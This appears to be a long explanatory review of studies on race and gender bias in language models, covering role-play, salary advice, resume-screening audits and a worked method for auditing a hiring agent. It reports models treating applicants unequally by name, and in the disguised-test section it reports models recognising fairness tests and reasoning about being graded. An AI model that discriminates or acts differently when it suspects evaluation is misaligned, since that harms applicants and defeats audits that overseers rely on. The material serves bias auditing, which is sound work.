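The total with roles was 107,580. Removing the roles lowered the count in every model, by 23.8% on average, so roles added bias but most of it remained without them. It's unclear whether the particular role mattered. *Role-Play Paradox in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral usually gave more stereotyped answers in a role, even when the role was a coin or a date. Perhaps role-play mainly makes a model less likely to decline a loaded question. Li, Chen and colleagues didn't test roles like coins, so their comparison can't separate this effect from that of the particular role.

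In the same study, roles defined by race produced biased answers about 42% of the time and roles defined by gender about 27%, the lowest of the 11 attributes. But GPT-4o wrote different questions for each role, so the difference may arise because the racial roles received more provocative ones. The prejudice in an answer also need not concern the role's own attribute. For example, a model playing a role defined by race might prefer younger workers to older ones.

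Human reviewers agreed with the answer key for about 94% of the yes/no and choice questions they checked, but with the judges on only 80.7% of the "why" answers. The judges missed 2.6% of biased answers, so most of the disagreements were false alarms. "Why" questions supplied half of the answers counted as biased, and perhaps a third of those would not have seemed biased to a human reader. GPT-4o-mini was also both a judge and one of the tested models, although the paper says the two uses were kept separate. The comparison with and without roles is more reliable than the totals. The totals come from questions designed to provoke biased answers, so they can't show how often bias occurs in ordinary use.

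### Exams, marking and salaries

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave three different tasks to each of four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

In the first task, the models took multiple-choice exams in 18 subjects as personas that differed by sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were statistically significant, and two remained so after a correction for multiple tests. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so a gap of fewer than six correct answers could not reach significance. But averages across all subjects also show little difference between the sexes. GPT-4o Mini scored 70.2% as a woman and 69.8% as a man, and Claude scored 66.8% as both. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* likewise found that personas had no effect or small negative effects on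 performance on 2,410 factual questions.

In the second task, a user stated their sex and asked the model whether their answer to an exam question was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong answers. This leniency can disadvantage women, because a student learns less when her tutor approves her mistakes.

In the third task, a user applying for a junior or senior job in Denver asked what salary to open negotiations with, and each model answered 30 times for every combination of persona, field and level. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were significant, where chance would produce about 20. In various cases the models suggested substantially less to women than to men, and less to people of colour and Hispanic applicants. The researchers then combined the personas with the highest and lowest average figures. A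 "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher advice than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 settings. Choosing the extremes made a gap likely, and "expatriate" and "refugee" suggest different work histories, so this result doesn't isolate the effects of gender and race.

One reason for the contrast is that a model often gives the same answer to an exam question almost every time. Suppose an identity cue lowers the log-odds of an answer by 0.4 (an invented figure). If the model had a 99% chance of giving that answer, the chance falls to 98.5%, a change that a 100-question test would almost never detect. If the chance was 50%, it falls to 40%. Salary advice has no single correct figure, so the model's answers vary more, and the same small shift is visible in their average.

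A small effect of an assigned identity can also grow over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task 82% of the time, but at 98.5% per step it completes only 74%. This might help explain why results in the card game were so much less stable than exam scores, though it can't explain why results on the database tasks were stable.

The identity also belonged to the model in the exam, but to the user in the marking and salary advice tasks. A model might ignore an identity it is told to adopt and still adjust its advice to the person asking, so the type of task may not explain the whole contrast. The results do show that exam scores that stay the same across identities are no evidence that a model gives men and women the same advice about pay.

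### When the identity belongs to the user

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, also assigned the identity to the user, but chose a task with a right answer. They told two models that they were assisting a developer of a given nationality, gender and level of experience, then gave them 1,055 programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% without this information and about 66% with it. It scored lower with all 18 user profiles than with the neutral prompt, but only the drop for a junior, non-binary Indian developer (to 64.0%) was significant after correction. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did better with all 18 profiles than with the neutral prompt, though a fifth of its responses were missing.

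The eighteen results are not conclusive, even though they all go in the same direction, because they rely on the same neutral run. If Gemini happened to do well in that run, every profile would look worse. Comparing the profiles with one another avoids this problem, and the averages for women, men and non-binary developers were less than half a point apart. Junior developers got correct code about one point less often than senior ones.

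The identities affected the text more clearly than the correctness of the code. About 65% of Gemini's responses contained a culturally specific greeting, such as "Hola" or "Namaste". The researchers tried five ways of presenting the user and kept the one that produced the most signs of the assigned identity in the text, so a subtler prompt would probably produce fewer.

An assistant with a memory may have information about a user's identity even when the prompt doesn't state it. Sorokovikova and colleagues note that ChatGPT has been able to use earlier conversations to personalise its responses since April 2025, so it may already have a user's gender on record when she asks about a salary. None of the experiments above tested that situation. They all stated the identity outright, usually in a single sentence, whereas a memory might hold a first name, a mention of a pregnancy and a complaint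 about parking at a mosque, scattered over months. The model could infer the wrong identity, or infer the right one without changing its answers. The chatbots that Kantharuban and colleagues tested did change their recommendations in response to incidental cues, but that doesn't show whether such cues also affect how well an agent books a flight or repairs a program. The newest models in these experiments date from the summer of 2025.

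A fair test would give the same agent two long histories that differ only in incidental signs of gender or race, and another two that differ only in a detail such as a favourite colour. It would repeat each run and include tasks with and without a right answer. Users can't easily run such a test themselves. For example, a woman who receives a low salary figure sees only her own answer and may not know what the assistant has remembered about her.

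## What models do with names when they screen job applicants

When Maria applies to run a ward, her name may be the only thing in the application that suggests her gender or race. Economists used names to test employers for discrimination long before language models existed, and most audits of models in hiring copy their method, the paired-resume audit. The tester submits two applications that differ only in an identity cue, usually the name, and compares how often each succeeds.

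### How employers responded

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented resumes to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. They chose names that were much more common in one racial group in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black. They answered most advertisements with four resumes, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one resume in each pair a Black-sounding name.

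Applications under names such as Emily Walsh received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for names such as Lakisha Washington. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience. A stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants.

The method measures how employers respond to a racially distinctive name, which isn't quite the same as how they respond to race. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and employers might treat Black applicants with less distinctive names differently. The method also measures callbacks, which are only the first step towards a job.

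Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 percentage points larger among women than among men.

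### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models in the role of employer. They sampled 6,007 entry-level US job postings to match the companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and generated four pairs of applicants for each posting. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, both taken from the lists used in the two field experiments. After exclusions for missing data, 24,024 pairs remained.

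Each model was given one applicant at a time, along with the company, job title, location and date of the posting. The prompt instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant for a phone screen. The callback gap is the share of White-named applicants who got a "yes" minus the share for Black-named applicants.

Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer add equally to both shares, so they cancel out. The gap therefore depends only on the discordant pairs, in which the answers differed. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n is the number of all pairs, then

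gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 100 × 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats all pairs as independent, though, and four pairs shared each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also recalculated the gap 2,000 times on random resamples of the postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

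They compare this result with a gap of 1.6 points among human employers and conclude that the model was worse. But 1.6 is an adjusted figure, and the main estimate by Kline and colleagues is 2.1, the same as the model's. Percentage points are also an awkward unit for this comparison, because GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was "yes" for 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted only 24%. A Black name lowered an applicant's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 12% with the large employers, about 23% with GPT-3.5-turbo and about 35% with the employers of 2001.

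### Later models lean the other way

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. It was also the only one that significantly favoured men in a second test, which varied both race and gender and compared 48,048 man–woman pairs per model. The table gives the race and gender gaps in percentage points. Positive race gaps favour White names, positive gender gaps favour men, and "n.s." marks gaps that were not statistically significant. The last column gives the share of Black–White pairs that got different answers.

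| Model | Year | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 8.1% |
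| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | not reported | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

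(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and four showed no clear racial gap. After a correction for testing 14 models, the racial gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant, which leaves seven. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, though Gemma's small gap is also no longer significant after the correction. GPT-5.4-mini was the only model with no significant gap on race or gender even before the correction.

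These gaps are mostly smaller than the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, but they are still unequal treatment. Gao and colleagues regard neither the old direction of bias nor the new one as fair.

The average gap can also be near zero when many individual decisions change. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, about one in nine. It favored the White-named applicant in 1,382 of them and the Black-named applicant in 1,421, so it appears neutral on average. If the names caused those differences, thousands of applicants did better or worse because of their names.

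But the names may not have caused these differences. The researchers set the temperature to zero, but Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues found that answers can still vary at that setting. Sending some of the applications twice with the same name would have shown how often the answers change even when the name doesn't, but the paper reports no such check. Something else in the set-up may also have varied. GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the gender test extended the same set of profiles. The paper doesn't explain this gap.

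### How far the reversal can be trusted

The audit used only one prompt. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, describe an earlier study of hiring emails in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. A gap of half a point could therefore easily depend on the wording. They also cite an experiment in which realistic hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest racial gap in the table.

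The GPT-5 models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and every model had to answer in a single word, with no explanation. Either restriction might have affected the results. On the word-association test described earlier, reasoning reduced bias a lot in one model but hardly at all in another. The jobs were all entry-level, and many of the models were the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges, so an employer who uses a flagship model to fill a senior post can't learn much from these numbers.

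The most serious limitation is that the claim of a reversal over time rests on one model from 2023. Results from the 13 later models show fairly consistently that recent systems don't favour White names when given this prompt, but they can't show what models in general did before 2024. Another audit of GPT-3.5 found something quite different.

### The same model, with women ahead

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and then assigned names at random, so the groups had similar qualifications on average, though the resumes weren't in matched pairs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men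 0.30 points lower.

Even an average loss of 0.30 points out of 100 can affect who advances. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so this loss is equivalent to 6% of Black men dropping five points. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would get through. Compared with similar White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and White women 1.4 points more likely.

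VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an expanded version of the same researchers' study, with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. The gender result matches what Gao and colleagues found in later models but differs from their result for GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured men.

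The race results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies divide people differently. The scores from An and colleagues give Black applicants an average of (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 = 0.04 and White applicants an average of (0.223 + 0) / 2 = 0.11. The gap is only 0.07 points, which was barely significant, because Black women's advantage of 0.16 over White women partly offsets Black men's penalty of 0.30 relative to White men. An audit that compared Black and White applicants without separating men from women would have found almost no bias, even though the model scored Black men lower.

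The published race gaps for the 14 models combine men and women. A model could therefore favour Black names overall and still reject more Black men than White men, as long as Black women gained enough. The gender test collected the answers needed to check this, but the paper doesn't report them separately for Black men. The pattern also differs from that among large employers, where the penalty for a Black name was larger for women.

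### An older kind of screening

Before chatbots, software commonly found relevant documents by comparing them mathematically with a query, and Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a modern form of this. Their three models wrote no answers. Each converted a text into a vector, here called an embedding, and the similarity between a resume r and a job description d was

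sim(r, d) = v_r · v_d

where v_r and v_d are the two embeddings, scaled to the same length. The dot product is higher when they point in similar directions. The researchers put names at the top of 554 real resumes, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the most similar 10% for each job. They then tested whether each group made up its fair share of the selected resumes.

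White names did significantly better in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. Results for White men and White women differed little, so the overall preference for men is another average that describes some groups poorly.

These percentages count how often a difference was significant and are a poor guide to its size. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) later re-analysed the data to show, among other things, how severe the consequences would be. It treats the study as an example of how to report fairness results more usefully to people outside research.

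Much of the apparent racial preference was a preference for common names. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, which is about the ratio of White to Black Americans. When they used White names that were as rare as the Black names, Black names won in 51.9% of the tests and White names in only 22.2%. An applicant called Latisha would still be at a disadvantage, because real Black names are often rarer, but the result is poor evidence that the models had learned to associate Black people with bad work.

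### Hired more often, for less money

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 120 resumes. For each resume, they asked the model separately how qualified the candidate was, whether it would hire them, and what total pay it would offer. They signalled gender either with common names such as Emily and Jacob or with a gender-neutral name followed by pronouns, such as "Jordan (she/her)".

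Taken together, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire women than men with the same resume, and they usually rated women higher. Yet most of the models offered women less money. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar overall, though one model offered women 89 cents on the dollar in one field with one version of the prompt. The preference for hiring women was also uneven. Of the six models tested with gendered names and the plain prompt, only GPT-3.5 and the middle-sized Llama 2 showed a significant difference.

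The split between hiring and pay also appears in newer work. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 resumes, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate salaries while playing each of two recruiter roles. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. When playing an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher for men on average. The same model called back women more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

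However, the male and female versions also had different, stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of the four models still gave men higher estimates in the ordinary recruiter role, but only one did in the senior role. Where detectable, the remaining gap was between a third and three-fifths of the original.

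A model can favour women in hiring and still suggest lower pay for them without having contradictory beliefs about women, because its answers need not be consistent across separate conversations. "Should I hire her?" resembles the questions that developers test for discrimination, while a salary estimate looks like a request for a fact about the labour market, where women do earn less. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, in which salary advice differed by gender while exam answers hardly did.

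### Why the audits disagree

| Study | What the model did | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no | Men ahead in GPT-3.5-turbo, women in most later models | White names ahead in GPT-3.5-turbo, Black names or neither later |
| An and colleagues | Gave a score out of 100 | Women ahead | Black men behind, Black women ahead |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Supplied embeddings for a ranking | Men ahead more often | White names ahead, reversed with equally common names |
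| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hired, rated and set pay | Women ahead in hiring, behind in pay | Not tested |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men ahead | Varied by model |

Differences between the resumes are unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, because the last three studies all took theirs from the same public collection and still reached different conclusions about gender.

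The form of the decision is a more plausible explanation for the audits' different results. A yes-or-no answer changes only when a name pushes an applicant across the model's threshold, and thresholds vary greatly. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants in one audit, so names could matter there mainly for the weakest tenth. In the other audit, the cutoff of 80 points mattered for applicants near the top third. A name could conceivably help strong applicants and hurt weak ones. Both results for GPT-3.5 would then be right, but nobody has tested this by scoring the same resumes both ways.

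There is some direct evidence that the format matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the names did. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* examines a further complication, the order in which a model reads two applicants when it compares them side by side.

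Results also depend on how the applicant's identity is signalled. In two of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the pay gap was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. A pronoun states gender directly, while a name also carries associations with age and class, and the retrieval study showed that its familiarity matters too. The dialect experiment by Hofmann and colleagues showed that a model may treat a group well when the group is named, yet treat its members badly when only their dialect identifies them.

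The date of the model matters less than the idea of a reversal suggests. The original versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 date from 2023 or earlier, and both models favoured women for hiring in the test with gendered names. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. Audits of the same version of a model can also reach opposite verdicts. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two resume audits of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias and the other none. The safest conclusion is that an audit describes how a model does a particular task with a particular prompt.

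### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first learned to prefer White names from their training text, that post-training then pushed them towards favouring Black and female applicants, and that better methods have since moved them towards neutrality. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they also suspect post-training. This explanation is reasonable, because companies do train models to avoid discrimination, and a model that has learned to be careful about bias against Black applicants might overcorrect and favour them.

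The post-training explanation remains a hypothesis, and the 14-model audit supports it less than the paper implies. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the explanation works only if post-training changed between 2023 and 2024, which the audit didn't examine. The results also don't show a general drift towards neutrality. Three OpenAI models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

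The paper also argues that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, as they would if they had a common cause. The correlation calculated from the published figures is weak (0.31), and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear racial preference, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap but a modest gender gap.

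Other explanations are possible. The later models were trained on newer text, which may discuss hiring discrimination more. They may also have learned to associate the audit's names with studies of racism, since the audit took them from published lists, and Lakisha and Jamal are in the title of one of the best-known experiments in economics. An auditor could check this by adding equally distinctive Black names that appear in no published study. If the preference for Black applicants were smaller with those names, the association would be part of the explanation.

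Testing the hypothesis itself would require an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after post-training, as the makers of OLMo have. A model that has only been pretrained may not follow an instruction to answer in one word, but the auditor can still measure its probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" was more probable for White names after pretraining but for Black names after post-training, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. Repeating the measurement after each stage of post-training would show where the change happened. If Black names were already ahead after pretraining, the cause would have to be in the pretraining text. Running the same audit on Llama 2 and other models from 2023 would be even easier, and would show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical of its time.

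## How a bias audit of an agent is carried out

Most of the hiring studies tested a model with a prompt that the researchers wrote. An employer has the narrower question of whether its own agent, with its particular instructions, tools and cut-off score, treats people differently because of their gender or race. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an agent to screen applications for nursing jobs (the agent and its results are invented). It reads each application, looks up the nurse's licence in an official register, can email the nurse one question, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see only the applicants who score 70 or more.

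### Define the decision and the harm

The auditor first writes down exactly what the audit covers, which here is the model version, the instructions, the register lookup, the email step and the cut-off of 70. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) treats readiness for use as a property of the whole configuration, because a change to any part can change which applicants pass. The decision being audited is whether a recruiter sees the application. A score of 85 instead of 90 makes no difference, but a score of 69 instead of 70 means the recruiter never sees it.

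The harm is allocational, and the natural standard of comparison is the same application with only the identity changed. The auditor and the hospitals should also agree in advance how large a gap would matter, because hospitals that set the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to put it just above the gap found. If 10,000 Black nurses apply each year, a gap of one percentage point means about 100 fewer of them get a recruiter's attention.

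### Names signal more than race and gender

Auditors usually vary the applicant's name, because every application has one. But "Mildred" suggests an older woman, and other names suggest a social class or a childhood abroad. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked what the names in their test of hiring, lending and medical decisions conveyed. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but the impression of social class varied with it. They therefore describe any gap in decisions as a response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

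An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing names of similar popularity and typical age in each group. The auditor can also ask the agent's own model, in separate conversations, to guess the race, gender, age and class of a person with each name. If the model takes Maria for an Italian, her name does not test how the agent treats Hispanic nurses. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 full names from a validated database but did not measure how the models read them. They acknowledge that a small gap could be partly due to a model missing the cue. They did check that no single name was responsible for their results, by leaving out each one in turn.

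More explicit cues also have problems. In one test in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave applicants an award or membership from an association for professionals of a particular race or gender. When two applicants were equally qualified, the models wrongly preferred a White man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. But an award from an association for White professionals might suggest political views as well as race, so the gap is hard to interpret.

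### Match the applications

Each pair of applications should be identical except for the cue, and every group should receive every application equally often. This rule is easy to break by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran had five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. When they tested reworded hiring instructions on a smaller sample, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names averaged 3.43.

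The way names were assigned explains what looked like a strong bias brought out by the new wording. The assignment rule had put the Black names on weaker applications, which had also averaged lower under the original wording (2.96 against 3.39). When the researchers reassigned the names so that every application went equally often to each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

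Identical applications cause a different problem if the agent sees them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application and allowed ties. The models always tied all four when the copies differed only in the race the name suggested. But they also always did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models are racially biased.

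The researchers therefore relied on a disguised test, in which each prompt contained four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. With this design, bias can be detected only in averages over many prompts.

Disguise also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked in an open question what a request was for, the models described 89% of the prompts with identical copies as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. The figure for disguised prompts rose to 70% when the question was multiple-choice and included "a test of fairness" as an option. It was 74% for prompts that compared no groups, so the option itself probably suggested the answer.

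OpenAI reports a similar pattern in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model. In simulations of ordinary use, the model very rarely reasoned about being graded, but it did this much more often in some artificial tests. Because the hospitals' agent scores one nurse at a time, the auditor can make the audit look more like ordinary use by sending the two copies separately, mixed in with unrelated applications.

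### Run the agent as the hospitals run it

The audit should use the same instructions, tools and output format that are used for real applicants. The reasoning setting can matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran switched step-by-step reasoning off in most of their runs. When they switched it on for two models, a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This check was exploratory, but an audit with the wrong setting could find a gap that doesn't affect real applicants, or miss one that does.

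The auditor needs a test copy of the official register that includes the invented nurses. Otherwise the lookup would fail for every test application, which might lower all the scores to below 70. The auditor also needs an inbox that receives the agent's questions and returns the same answers whatever the applicant's name.

When an agent compares several applicants at once, the audit needs to check whether their order affects the result. In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a position. This effect was about twice as large as the largest difference between groups (0.094 against 0.049 standard deviations), though the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. An auditor can deal with order effects by showing each set of applicants in every order, or by rotating applicants evenly through the positions. Switching between rating and ranking did not detectably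 change the differences between groups.

Repeat runs show how often the agent changes its answer when the application stays the same. If the agent reaches different decisions on 5.8% of pairs with different names and on 4% of pairs with the same name, most of the differences in the first group are noise. Earlier studies found that repeat runs are still needed when the temperature is set to zero.

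Noise is also easy to misjudge when there are more than two groups, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of groups. For six random numbers that follow a bell curve, this gap is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity.

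If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, two runs differ by 3.4 points on average, while the range across six runs averages 7.6. An audit of six groups should therefore compare the range of their scores with the range across six identical runs. With corrected methods, a small but consistent effect remained in four of the hiring set-ups, in which names that suggest White men scored lowest. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise, or roughly half a point to one point in this example.

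The auditor should log each of the agent's steps along with its final decision. Suppose the agent emails 12% of the nurses called Maria to ask for proof of a licence, but only 8% of those called Michael. The nurses called Maria then face more delay and have more chances to drop out, even if both groups advance equally often. The auditor can also use the log to find the cause of a gap. If the register lookup fails on double surnames such as Lopez García, Hispanic nurses will score lower because of a software fault, and retraining the model won't fix it.

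Morla and colleagues recorded requests for information as a separate outcome, which few audits do. But each decision was a single reply, so the models could request more information without receiving any. An audit of a working agent would have to follow each request through to the answer and the final score.

### How many pairs are enough?

The hospitals' main measure is the callback gap from the 14-model audit, which here is the share of White-named nurses who advance minus the share of Black-named nurses who do. The number of pairs they need depends on the gap they want to detect, g, and the share of pairs whose two outcomes differ, D. With n pairs, the standard error of the gap (its typical random error) is about √(D/n).

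Auditors commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For this, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. A result has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and another 0.84 puts four results in five above that line. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × D / g²

If a pilot finds different outcomes in 5.8% of pairs, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a gap of 2.1 points requires 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.021², or about 1,030 pairs. About 60 of those pairs would have different outcomes, with perhaps 41 favouring the White name and 19 the Black one. Detecting a gap of 0.5 points requires about 18,200 pairs, because halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. A noisier agent, whose outcomes differ in a larger share of pairs, also requires more pairs.

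| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 5.8% have different outcomes | Pairs needed if 11.7% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 1,030 | 2,080 |
| 1 point | 4,550 | 9,180 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 36,700 |

These figures hold only if the pairs are independent. If the auditor makes ten pairs from each application and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the figures must be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Collecting more applications is therefore better than trying more names on the same few. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 base applications for each field, which limits how far their results generalize.

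### Test several gaps without fooling yourself

The hospitals decide that a gap of one percentage point would matter, so the auditor runs 4,550 pairs, each from a different application. In 150 pairs only the White-named nurse advances, and in 114 only the Black-named nurse does. The gap is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.5, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

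By itself, this would count as significant. But the auditor planned four tests, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones and women's names with men's. If the agent had no bias, the chance of at least one significant result in four independent tests would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With the 36 tests that Vohra and Ravikiran planned, it would be 84%.

Holm's method, which Roy and colleagues used, lowers this risk by starting with a stricter threshold. The smallest of four p-values must be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next smallest below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. The hospitals' p-value of 0.03 fails at the first step.

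Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports as significant. None of their 36 comparisons remained significant after this correction. In lending, for example, Black names scored 0.045 points higher, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That implies a p-value of about 0.002, but if only one of 36 p-values is low, it has to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant.

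A result that fails such a test doesn't prove that the agent is fair. To support that claim, the auditor has to show that any gap is smaller than the limit set in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from the gaps in an earlier study of charitable aid. They could rule out gaps of that size in hiring, for both ratings and rankings, but they needed thousands of extra rankings to do so. They couldn't rule them out for rankings in lending or medical triage. The hospitals' interval extends to 1.5 points, above their limit of one, so the auditor can conclude neither that the agent is biased nor that it is fair.

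The auditor can also plant a known bias in the results to see whether the method finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 and recovered 0.48. When they planted a difference of 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the test was reliable only for larger gaps.

### Read, report and repeat

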